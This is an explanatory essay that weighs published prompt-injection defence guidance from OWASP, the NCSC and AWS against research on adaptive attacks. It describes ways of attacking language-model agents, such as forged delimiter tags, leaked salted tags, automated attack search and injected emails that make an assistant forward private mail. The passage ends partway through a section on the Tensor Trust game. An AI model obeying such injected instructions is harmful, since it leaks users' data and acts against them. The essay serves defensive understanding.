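# Does practitioner guidance on prompt injection defence match the research evidence?

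## What is prompt injection, and how are defences against it tested?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model depart from what the application's developer or user asked for. The name dates from 2022. Since then developers have connected models to mailboxes, browsers, databases and code editors, so an injection can now move data or trigger actions as well as spoil an answer. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year running. Recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

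### One sequence of text

Suppose a company gives its staff a mail assistant that reads incoming mail, answers questions about it and can send mail on an employee's behalf. The ability to send mail makes it an agent, meaning a model that can call tools. When an employee asks for a summary of the latest messages, the application handles three pieces of text: the system prompt *s*, which holds the developer's standing instructions; the employee's request *u*; and the messages *d*, which the application fetches from the mailbox.

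The application joins the pieces end to end, an operation written ⊕, to form *x = s ⊕ u ⊕ d*. It adds role tags, which are short markers that label each piece's source, and splits the whole into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses this single sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, P(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The software picks a token, appends it and repeats the step. If the resulting text is formatted as a call to the send-mail tool, ordinary code in the application carries out the call.

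Anyone who knows the employee's address can write part of *d* and so control some of the tokens on which every later prediction depends, including the prediction of a tool call. The formula does not distinguish those tokens from the developer's. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model does not separate instructions from data and only predicts the next token.

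The title of that article refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, finds a similar flaw behind both attacks, since in each case data and instructions share a channel. But the comparison is misleading about the fix. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never interprets that text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. David C thinks they may never have one, and worries that experienced web developers will assume otherwise.

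Role tags appear to provide the missing boundary, and developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the tags affect which role a model internally assigns to text. They used probes, small classifiers that estimate the role assigned to each token from the model's internal activations. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the classes differed only in their tags. They then ran the probes on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, as it processed a short conversation about gardening.

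Passages containing the model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent on the reasoning role with correct tags and 83 per cent with every tag removed. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in tags that mark user text, the same passages still scored 85 per cent as reasoning and only 2 per cent as user text, so the style of the writing affected the scores more than the tags did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time where the probes registered the least confusion and 70 per cent where they registered the most. That correlation could have some other cause, but Ye and colleagues also intervened directly. They rephrased attacks built on forged reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

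Some researchers are trying to build a boundary between instructions and data into the network. *ASIDE* (2025) gives tokens a different internal representation depending on which of the two they belong to, because fine-tuning a standard architecture does not enforce any separation.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker types into the application, as when a customer tries to make a support chatbot reveal its system prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in a page, email or file that the model later reads, and never uses the application. The mail assistant is exposed mainly to indirect injection. The victim is then its user, who may only have asked for a summary.

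According to NIST, such a message could make the assistant forward private mail to the attacker or send copies of the message to everyone in the contact list, as a computer worm does. The danger extends beyond the laboratory, and Microsoft has issued a public vulnerability entry, CVE-2025-32711, for an injection delivered by email.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) cites that case as an example of the attack in a real application. The study drew on a public contest, opened in December 2024, in which people attacked a simulated mail assistant. An entrant wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant a question or requested a summary. The entrant won only if the application fetched the email, the defences failed to flag it, and the model called the send-mail tool with the right recipient and content. On the hardest level, the outgoing message also had to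 contain a profit forecast from somebody else's email. An attack on a mail assistant can fail at any of these steps, so a test that measures only one of them can't show that the whole attack would succeed.

Jailbreaking is a different problem, but people often call it prompt injection, as Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about the subject, has complained. An article at Learn Prompting, a teaching site, describes how its author came to accept the distinction after a public exchange with Willison and others. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose intent the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, users work against the model's designer, usually to obtain content that could harm the public, whereas in an injection, an attacker makes the system act against its user's wishes, for instance by deleting files or sending email.

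Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap. Someone who types a fake system message into a chatbot to get round its rules is doing both, and an attacker can hide a jailbreak in a web page. The distinction still matters for defenders, because a filter that detects instructions for making a weapon will not catch a polite injected request to forward an invoice.

### What a test counts

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a case and how many tries the attacker had. Nasr and colleagues report three very different rates for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence. A stock attack template succeeded in 30 per cent of scenarios. An automated search that could query the system up to 800 times per scenario succeeded in 100 per cent of them, with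 a median of 13 queries to the first success. In a public contest, 5.8 per cent of the entries against it on one scenario succeeded. The contest figure is low because it is a share of all entries submitted, including careless ones.

An attack with a 1 per cent chance of working on each independent try has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of working at least once in a hundred tries. Attackers can make that many tries by email for almost no money.

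Defences can also mistake harmless text for an attack, which is called a false positive. A detector could catch every injection by rejecting all mail, so its success rate should be reported with its false positive rate. Abdelnabi and colleagues set the detectors in their contest to keep false positives below 5 per cent on their calibration data. At a rate of 5 per cent, an assistant handling 200 harmless messages a day would block ten of them, which many offices would find hard to accept.

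A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, places an agent in a simulated workplace and plants injections in what the agent's tools return, but its built-in attacks are static. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they show whether a defence handles familiar attacks. However, a model can pass them without recognising where a piece of text came from. Ye and colleagues contrast that ability with memorisation, where the model refuses because the request resembles one from its training. A memorised refusal may fail when someone rewords the request.

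An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence and keeps trying. The mail contest allowed this. Its 839 participants made 461,640 submissions over two phases, with feedback on each and no penalty for failure. Abdelnabi and colleagues told participants how the defences operated but withheld some details, including the system prompt, the exact markers around the emails and the name of the mail tool. After the first phase, they strengthened the defences and invited new attempts.

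### What the attacker is allowed to know

Security testers normally tell attackers how a defence works. The reasoning goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. An army can replace a stolen key more easily than a whole system. Claude Shannon later put the idea as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (2023), an encyclopedia entry, contrasts this maxim with "security through obscurity". Many injection defences are already public, as research papers, open-source code or product documentation.

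Knowing the defence is one thing and having access to the model is another. Testers usually choose among several levels of access:

- With *white-box* access the attacker can inspect the model's parameters and internal states, and can calculate how each change to the input shifts the output.
- With *black-box* access the attacker can only submit inputs and observe what comes back. In the more generous version this includes the model's numerical scores for possible outputs; in the stricter one it is the final text or label alone.
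- *Grey-box* access covers the cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.

NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Testers use white-box tests to find the worst case. An attacker can also combine full knowledge of a defence with black-box access by reading the paper that describes it and then trying messages through the normal interface.

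Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They test whether a defence can be broken at all, regardless of the effort required. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure in the way that good cryptography is. Whether a small firm should judge its mail assistant by that standard is disputed, and the answer depends on who is likely to attack it and what they could gain.

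### Two studies of adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released their study in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security in 2026. They attacked 12 defences with four methods, each of which repeatedly proposes attacks, scores them, selects the best and updates its approach.

The gradient method needs white-box access. It calculates which token changes make the desired output more likely, and the researchers used it against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning method, a language model writes attacks and is trained to produce more like those that score well. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, and the researchers gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence. The search method uses one model to rewrite promising attacks and another to grade them from 1 to 10. Against detectors,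 it also received the detector's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see. The fourth method was a contest with more than 500 people, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, but were not told which defence, if any, they faced.

| Kind of defence | Defences and how they work | Attacks used |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting marks off untrusted text; the sandwich defence repeats the user's request after it | Search and contest |
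| Prompting | RPO adds a safety prompt found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning and gradient |
| Training | StruQ trains the model on examples of injection; Circuit Breakers trains it against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning |
| Training | Meta SecAlign trains the model to resist injection | Search and contest |
| Detection | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor classify text as safe or unsafe | Search and contest |
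| Hidden check | Data Sentinel tests whether the input disrupts a secret dummy task | Reinforcement learning |
| Hidden check | MELON runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and compares tool calls | Search and contest |

More than 90 per cent of attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are defences against jailbreaking rather than prompt injection. The benchmarks also differ from one defence to another, so the researchers warn against ranking the defences by their scores. They left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would inevitably fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study therefore has little bearing on containment, meaning limits that ordinary code places on what a model can reach or do.

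*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026), a study from the company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, tested a narrower danger. The researchers put three secrets into a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker then tried to get the chatbot to reveal them. This is direct injection with black-box access. After each round of ten attacks, the attacker kept the best five, rewrote them and added new approaches from a library of more than 40 strategies. Every configuration faced 25 rounds. Longer campaigns, which left out the undefended baseline, ran until the chatbot had revealed nearly everything or 500 rounds had passed.

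The first of the nine configurations had no defence. The next five each added one measure to the input or the prompt: a rule against revealing credentials, input sanitisation backed by a classifier, delimiters around the user's text, a stated ranking of instructions, or security rules at both ends of the prompt. The seventh used an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. The last two combined the five input and prompt measures, one with the output filter and one without.

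Scoring was mechanical and involved no human judgement. A reply earned 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more consecutive words from the system prompt, and any score above zero counted as a leak. The output filter and the scorer both look for exact strings, so both could miss a secret written in code, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The main campaigns used Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attacker and target, with its safety filters off. The researchers report repeat runs only for the two configurations that withstood the attacks, so for each of the other defences, the round at which it broke seems to come from a single campaign.

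Swept AI sells this kind of security testing, so it has a commercial interest in the paper's recommendation to keep sensitive AI systems away from the public until tools like its own have verified their defences. The discussion section also overstates the result in one place, reporting complete disclosure across all nine configurations when two of them never leaked. These problems don't invalidate the measurements, but they are a reason to rely more on the logged outcomes than on the recommendations.

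Both studies suggest three questions to ask about any advice on prompt injection. The first is whether it claims to prevent attacks or only to make them less likely to work, which is a much weaker claim. David C tells readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" injection. The second is whether it addresses a stranger who pastes a well-known phrase into one email or somebody who rewrites the email until it works. The third is what evidence it cites, which may be an adaptive test with a stated number of tries and a false positive rate, a static benchmark, or nothing.

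## What do the widely used guides tell developers to do?

Developers who want to protect something like the mail assistant can turn to security bodies, government agencies, cloud providers and software companies. Seven publications give an idea of the range of advice:

- OWASP (2024), the "2025" edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which came out on 18 November 2024.
- OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), its successor, dated 3 August 2026.
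- OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention*, a cheat sheet for developers.
- David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).
- AWS's *Best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks*, part of a guide that Amazon's cloud business published in March 2024, although the page shows no date.
- CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, an undated page from a security company, which follows OWASP's version 1.1 of October 2023.
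- Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, a post from a maker of business software.

The selection isn't random, and it leaves out the documentation of model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It can show how far published advice differs, but not how common each recommendation is.

OWASP has the widest influence of these publishers. It is a foundation with no legal authority, but auditors and corporate buyers treat its lists as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide to the new edition by the security vendor Respan. The wording and order of an OWASP list therefore matter more than they would in a company blog.

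### Wording and marking the prompt

OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection lists seven measures. The first is to set out the model's role, capabilities and limits in the system prompt, restrict it to particular tasks or topics, and instruct it to ignore attempts to change its core instructions. For the mail assistant, developers would write that it summarises mail and answers questions about it, and that nothing in a message can change its rules.

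OWASP tells developers to "enforce strict context adherence" through the system prompt. But a system prompt is only text in the model's input, and no separate mechanism checks that the model has complied. Enforcement in the usual security sense would require code that blocks forbidden actions.

The sixth measure on OWASP's list is to separate untrusted content and label it clearly. OWASP gives it one sentence and does not explain what the label should look like or how to stop an attacker from forging one.

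AWS's guidance covers tag forgery in detail. Its template is for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Developers often wrap the parts of such a prompt in tags. An attacker who guesses a tag's name can put the same tag around hostile text, so that the model treats it as part of the developer's template. To prevent this, AWS uses "salted" tags, which contain a random string of letters and digits that changes every session. The prompt includes an instruction to follow only what is inside these tags, which an attacker can't copy without knowing the string.

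AWS also notes that under this scheme, a model that uses tags in its answer may print the salted tag and so reveal the random string. The user could then forge the tag, perhaps to greater effect than before, because the prompt tells the model to follow instructions that carry it. The revised version puts all the instructions in one section, wrapped in a tag that consists only of the random string. AWS reports that the model then stopped revealing the string, and that the change helped against forged tags and other attempts to add instructions.

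AWS marks the trusted instructions, whereas the usual advice about delimiters, including OWASP's, is to label the untrusted text. Both defences work only if the model interprets the marker as intended. AWS's secret string prevents an attacker from imitating the tag, but the model can still act on untagged text, which the prompt only asks it to disregard.

AWS tested its measures on one RAG application running on Anthropic's Claude, and suggests that they will transfer to other models with some changes. It compares answers with and without the measures but gives no attack success rate. Besides security, AWS wanted the most benefit from the fewest added tokens, because most vendors charge for input by the token, and it warns that over-engineered templates reduce accuracy. The template is worth trying because it costs little and a developer can add it in an afternoon, but neither reason shows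 how well it would withstand a persistent attacker.

David C also recommends marking, though more modestly. He writes that Microsoft's researchers made injection harder by marking data sections in various ways, and that even putting outside content in XML tags can help. He gives this advice under the heading "Make it harder", after his advice on design.

### Filters and detectors

OWASP's third measure covers several kinds of filter. Developers should define sensitive categories and write rules for handling them, apply filters based on meaning ("semantic" filters), and scan for forbidden strings. They should also assess answers with the "RAG triad", which checks whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question, whether the answer is based on that text, and whether the answer addresses the question.

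The triad can catch an off-topic answer. It is less suited to one of OWASP's example attacks, in which someone alters a document in the collection that a RAG application searches. An answer that accurately repeats the altered document is supported by the retrieved text, so it could pass the groundedness check.

The second measure on the list, specifying an output format and checking it with ordinary code, has a similar gap. The code will reliably reject a malformed reply, but a request to send private mail to an attacker can be a well-formed tool call with a valid address in the right field. To stop this, the code would also have to check where the message is going.

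In addition to using tags, AWS uses the application's own model to detect attacks. The prompt describes common attack patterns and tells the model to return a fixed warning if it finds one. The AWS team had noticed that a model asked to reason step by step would go over a hostile instruction repeatedly and in too much detail, and could then follow it. The warning gives the model a way to stop early. These instructions focus on the user's query, so they address direct injection but not instructions hidden in retrieved documents. They also rely on the model under attack to detect the attack, and text that can mislead the model about its task may also mislead it about whether to return the warning.

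CrowdStrike recommends sanitising input, separating it from instructions and filtering it by rules. It says injection happens because the model treats user language as part of its instructions, and notes that very simple wording is sometimes enough. The NCSC gives a similar explanation, but its author, David C, tells readers to be wary of anything resembling a deny-list (a list of known bad phrases to block), because an attacker can reword a request in infinitely many ways.

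OWASP makes a similar admission in its cheat sheet, which also supplies filter code. It says that random changes to capital letters, spacing and word order will eventually produce a version of a prompt that gets past the guardrails. An attacker can do this without understanding the filter, by repeatedly submitting variations.

Red Hat extends the criticism to filters that use a second model to check the text going in and out. It calls these filters the most common mitigation but considers them inadequate so far. It prefers three approaches from research: an instruction hierarchy, which ranks some sources of instructions above others; separation of instructions from data; and damage containment. Application developers can start on containment now. The other two depend largely on the model's training and design, so most firms would have to wait for their supplier.

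The guides disagree less about filters than these passages suggest, because string checks have more than one use. A check on the model's output can look for something the developer knows exactly, such as a credential, as the output filter that withstood the attacks in Deep and colleagues' study did. A deny-list on the input has to anticipate wording that the attacker hasn't written yet. OWASP's guide recommends both input and output filtering in one short paragraph, and a reader could easily miss how much harder it is to filter input.

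### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C bases his advice on an older idea in computer security, the "confused deputy". This is a program that someone with fewer privileges induces to use its privileges on their behalf. His example is a recruitment tool that uses a model to judge whether a CV meets the employer's requirements. A candidate, who has no authority over the decision, hides an instruction in the CV that gets the model to use its authority to recommend an interview.

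Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and the data it processes. Researchers are trying to detect injections, train models to favour genuine instructions and mark which text is data. He sees all three as attempts to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. These methods may make an attack less likely to succeed, but he would not build a system whose safety depends on them.

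He therefore thinks developers should stop looking for a measure that removes the flaw and instead reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. Some risk will remain, and if a system can't tolerate it, he writes, the job may not be a good use for a language model.

His practical advice has four parts, which he aligns with ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard on baseline security for AI systems. The first is awareness. Developers, security teams and whoever owns the risk in the organisation need to know that this class of attack exists. They should also understand that no product or appliance will remove it completely, so that they plan for it in design and operation.

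The second part is design. He writes that the most important step is to understand that the model is inherently confusable. When a model can call tools, he advises developers to imagine handing those tools directly to the attacker and to ask what the worst result would be. The mail assistant can read an employee's whole mailbox and send messages in the employee's name, so its developers should assume that a stranger who writes to it might do both. Protection should then rest mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit the damage, not just on keeping hostile text away from it.

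David C borrows a simple rule for this from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied to the mail assistant, the rule would work as follows:

1. The employee asks for a summary of the latest messages.
2. The application fetches them, and one comes from a stranger.
3. Since a stranger has no right to send mail from the employee's account, the application's code switches off the send-mail tool before the model reads the message.
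4. The model writes its summary. If the stranger's message has persuaded it to forward private mail, the attempt fails because the tool is unavailable.

This works whether or not the model recognises the attack. However, the employee can no longer ask the assistant to read a customer's complaint and send a reply in one go, and tasks like that are much of an agent's appeal. The rule also protects only the tools. A hostile message could still make the summary false, and the employee might act on that summary.

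David C puts marking and similar techniques third, as ways to lower the chance that an attack works. Last, he advises monitoring, with enough logging to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its calls to tools and other software. He reasons that attackers will probably need to refine their attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal them early. This helps detect someone who experiments on the live system, but an attacker who can rehearse on their own copy of the same product may leave few failures to find.

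The article reports no experiments by the NCSC. It bases its case on how language models work and refers to Microsoft's research for the benefit of marking data. David C says only that there is "a good chance" a complete fix will never arrive. His design advice holds up even if he is wrong, because limits on tools reduce the damage from any injection that gets through, however often attempts succeed.

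He argues for urgency by pointing to the history of SQL injection. Attackers have used it since the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had defences. Better defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without designing against prompt injection.

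### Warnings and priorities

Three of these publications describe their measures in enough detail to compare directly: OWASP's prompt injection entry, the NCSC article and the AWS page. "Not mentioned" means that the measure is absent from that publication, though the organisation may cover it elsewhere.

| Measure | OWASP, 2025 edition | AWS | David C, NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters or other marking | Label untrusted content | Put a random tag around trusted instructions | Mark data to make attacks harder |
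| Role statement | Yes, first on the list | Tell the model to follow only the tagged section | Not mentioned |
| Sanitisation by fixed rules | Check strings in input and output | Not mentioned | Be wary of lists of bad phrases |
| Moderation | Filter sensitive categories | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Injection detector | Check answers for signs of malicious output | Have the model look for known attack patterns | An active research area, no complete fix |
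| Least privilege | Yes, fourth on the list | Not mentioned | The centre of the design |
| Human approval | For high-risk actions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Offered as | Risk reduction | Prevention of forged tags, risk reduction otherwise | Risk reduction |

None of the three guides promises to prevent prompt injection in general. AWS comes closest by saying that salted tags "stop" tag spoofing, which is only one of many attack techniques. OWASP says it is "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention" and that neither RAG nor fine-tuning fully solves the problem.

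The warning has little effect on the order of OWASP's list. The first three measures are the role statement, the output format and the filters. Least privilege (giving the model only the access it needs) is fourth, and human approval for risky actions is fifth. OWASP doesn't describe the numbering as a ranking, and a team that carried out all seven measures would have some containment. But a team with only a week may well start at the top, and it could finish the week with a carefully worded system prompt and filters but no reduction in the model's permissions.

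OWASP also introduces all seven measures as ways to "mitigate the impact" of injections. That describes least privilege and human approval well. A role statement or an input filter may make successful attacks rarer, but it does not limit the damage when one succeeds. A developer who treats the seven as interchangeable could choose the two or three that are easiest to implement and believe that the impact is under control.

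Neither OWASP nor AWS gives a success rate, a number of tries or a false positive rate for any measure it recommends. The NCSC article gives none either, although its main recommendation needs such figures less. A developer can confirm that code has disabled a tool by reading the code or trying to call the tool, but nobody can do the same for whether a model will follow a role statement, because that depends on how the model responds to text nobody has written yet.

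### What OWASP changed in 2026

*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel told the Infosecurity Europe conference that prompt injection remained an "unresolved problem", two months before the 2026 edition appeared. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of that edition, OWASP now considers it most effective to design the surrounding system on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. Developers should then limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

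This is very close to the NCSC's position. OWASP's 2025 edition already included least privilege and human approval, and it advised testers to treat the model as an untrusted user. But containment was then only one group of measures partway down a list, whereas OWASP now wants developers to base the design on it.

Changes in how companies use models help explain the shift. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, lists three additions to the scope of the prompt injection entry: attacks that cross between media such as text and images, injected text that persists in a model's memory, and the wider damage that an agent can do. Respan explains that an injection that gets into an agent's long-term memory or a document store can affect every later session that reads from there.

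*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, notes that the entry has gained a good deal of material on agents. It quotes one of the new examples, which OWASP calls "trusted-surface indirect injection". An attacker plants text in a channel that staff trust but almost anyone can write to, such as a support ticket, a feedback form or an issue tracker. An employee's agent reads the text and acts on it with the employee's credentials, perhaps copying private code or database contents that the attacker could not have copied directly.

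The example is a confused deputy in David C's sense, and it shows why OWASP's earlier ordering suits agents badly. The attacker gains whatever access the employee's agent has. Rewording the system prompt doesn't change that access, but limiting the agent to reading the ticket system prevents the attacker from using it to reach a database.

OWASP's risk ranking has moved in the same direction. "Excessive agency", its term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, was eighth in 2023, sixth in the 2025 edition and third in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises developers to reduce the number of tools and limit what each tool can do and its permissions. Respan adds that credentials belong in trusted code, and that privileged calls should go through a policy engine, ordinary software that checks a call's purpose and details when it runs. For the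 mail assistant, the engine might compare an outgoing message's recipient with the one the employee named.

NTTデータ先端技術 says in its column that the text on excessive agency has changed little, and infers that events have caught up with a risk people had already foreseen. The ranking is also an unreliable guide to which defences OWASP values, because it reflects a community vote on how serious each risk is, combined for the first time with records of incidents. "Improper output handling", the failure to check a model's output before another program uses it, fell from fifth place to tenth. Yet checking output is a form of containment too, and Respan says that the entry did not shrink.

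The new edition also weakens the case for treating a role statement as a control. OWASP has renamed "system prompt leakage" as "hidden context exposure" and widened it to cover developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy text. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP's project, reports that developers should assume outsiders can discover all of this, keep passwords and other secrets out of it, and not use it as the only control on who may do what. A sentence in the system prompt forbidding the mail assistant to forward confidential messages would break that last rule if no code enforced the ban.

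OWASP announced a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and its LLM list now concentrates on the model as one component of an application. According to Respan, OWASP recommends reading both lists. Teams that filed their controls under the old LLM list also need to check the numbering, because LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition and is "unbounded consumption", or uncontrolled use of computing resources, in the new one.

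Readers downloaded the 2026 edition more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese technology site, checked OWASP's pages on 5 and 12 August. The new edition was available from the project's resources page on both dates, but the main landing page for the list still presented the 2025 edition, with a statement that there was no newer one. A developer who used the landing page would have found the list that begins with a role statement.

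## Do delimiters, role statements and reminders stop an attacker who adapts?

The first measure on OWASP's 2025 list and everything on the AWS page consist of text that a developer adds to the prompt. A team can add it to the mail assistant without new software or access to the model's internals. This text often blocks familiar attacks, and in some settings it slows a persistent attacker a good deal, but it rarely stops one.

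### The techniques on the mail assistant

Suppose again that an employee asks for a summary of the latest messages, one of which is from an attacker who wants the assistant to forward private mail.

A developer who puts a role statement in the system prompt is relying on it to influence the output more than the attacker's request does. Some developers also declare priority levels, with the system prompt above everything else.

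With plain tags, the application puts a marker before and after each email and uses the system prompt to tell the model that the text between them is data. This assumes that the model keeps track of which text is inside the markers and refuses instructions found there. An attacker who knows the markers can undermine the first assumption by writing a closing marker in the email, so that the text after it seems to be outside the data. The random tags that AWS puts around the developer's instructions are much harder to forge, but they also rely on the model's obedience.

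Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways of marking untrusted text, which they developed at Microsoft:

1. *Delimiting* places a marker at each end of the email, like plain tags.
2. *Datamarking* runs a marker through the whole email, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character. The system prompt explains that text containing this character is data.
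3. *Encoding* converts the email into another form, such as base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode the email while it does the task.

With datamarking, the attacker has no closing marker to forge, because the marking doesn't depend on where the email starts and stops. Encoding makes the difference between data and instructions even more obvious, but it works only if the model can decode the text accurately.

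In the sandwich defence, the application sends the employee's request, then the emails, then the request again. The idea is that an injection works by distracting the model from its task, so a reminder after the hostile text should return it to that task. In an agent, the application repeats the request after every tool response, and *RAISED* (2026) notes that each repetition lengthens the prompt.

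Delimiters, role statements and reminders all leave the model to decide whether to follow an injected instruction. *MetaPI* (2026), which describes how to build injection tests for agents, points out that neither spotlighting nor sandwiching inspects the content of a tool's response or blocks a call. If the model issues a call to forward an email, nothing in the prompt can stop the application from sending it.

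### What a random marker prevents

A random marker protects well against one attack, a forged copy written in advance. If the application picks *k* characters at random from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*ᵏ chance of guessing the marker. The sample string on the AWS page has ten characters. With lower-case letters and digits, that gives 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possibilities, which is far too many to guess by sending emails.

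Hines and colleagues advise developers to assume that the attacker has read the entire system prompt, and to generate a new marker before every call to the model so that a leaked marker is useless by the time anyone can copy it. AWS changes its string only once per session, so a chatbot user who sees a leaked string could use it in their next message. Such leaks matter less for indirect injection, because an attacker who sends an email, for example, usually can't see the assistant's answers.

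However, an attacker doesn't have to forge a marker. The model may still follow the instructions in a hostile email that is correctly marked as untrusted, and randomising the marker doesn't prevent this. Ye and colleagues' experiments with probes suggest one reason, since the style of a passage had more effect than its tags on the role that the model assigned to it.

Training can make markers more effective. The markers in *LTBD* (2026) resist forgery because the model has learned special internal representations for them, and the paper states that a marker's visible text would not be enough. A developer who types a tag into a commercial model's prompt adds only the visible text.

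Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to an early change in telephone networks, which carried voices and control tones on the same line. Engineers moved the tones to frequencies that speech doesn't use. This ended accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to generate the tones and made long-distance calls for free. Telephone companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel. The researchers would like an equivalent of that channel, but see no straightforward way to build one with current models.

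### Microsoft's result from 2024

Hines and colleagues report in their abstract that spotlighting cut the attack success rate from more than 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. They tested three OpenAI models that are now very old: text-davinci-003, and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. They wrote 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation on one simple attack that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as a success only if it took over the reply completely, so a normal summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack.

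When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised documents without a defence, 50 to 60 per cent of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rate was 8 per cent with datamarking and 1.8 per cent with encoding.

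On GPT-3.5-Turbo, only encoding achieved the figure in the abstract. Yet Hines and colleagues advise against encoding with that model, because it made so many decoding errors that its ordinary work suffered. They recommend encoding for the most capable models, which at the time meant GPT-4, and at least datamarking for the rest. Datamarking did well on the other two models, with attack success rates of 1 per cent for GPT-4 on question answering and zero for text-davinci-003.

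The attacks in the test did not adapt to the defences, but the paper describes what an informed attacker could do. Delimiting is so easy to bypass that the researchers include it only for comparison and do not recommend it. An attack written without spaces would escape the simplest kind of datamarking, so they suggest inserting the marker at random positions. A simple letter-substitution cipher would be a poor choice for encoding, because the attacker could write text that becomes a plain instruction when the application encodes it.

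Much of this advice was lost as other people adopted the method. According to *RAISED*, the built-in spotlighting defence in AgentDojo, the workplace benchmark, uses delimiting with a fixed pair of markers. *MetaPI* also uses delimiting, but with a random marker for each run. OWASP's one sentence on labelling untrusted content doesn't distinguish between the forms of spotlighting. A developer can therefore follow OWASP's guide and cite the 2024 result while deploying delimiting, the one form that spotlighting's inventors rejected.

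Some later static tests also found these methods weak. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tested several defences on models with downloadable weights, and no prompt-based defence brought the success rate of one standard set of fixed attacks below 84 per cent. The attacks succeeded 84.1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and 86.5 per cent against a reminder. How well a marker works evidently depends a great deal on the model and the attacks.

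### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

People were breaking such prompts by hand before the spotlighting paper came out. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defences from an online game. Each defender wrote text before and after the attacker's input, and the model was supposed to grant access only to someone who entered a secret code. Successful defenders often used role statements, warnings, delimiters and repeated instructions, much the same measures the guides recommend.

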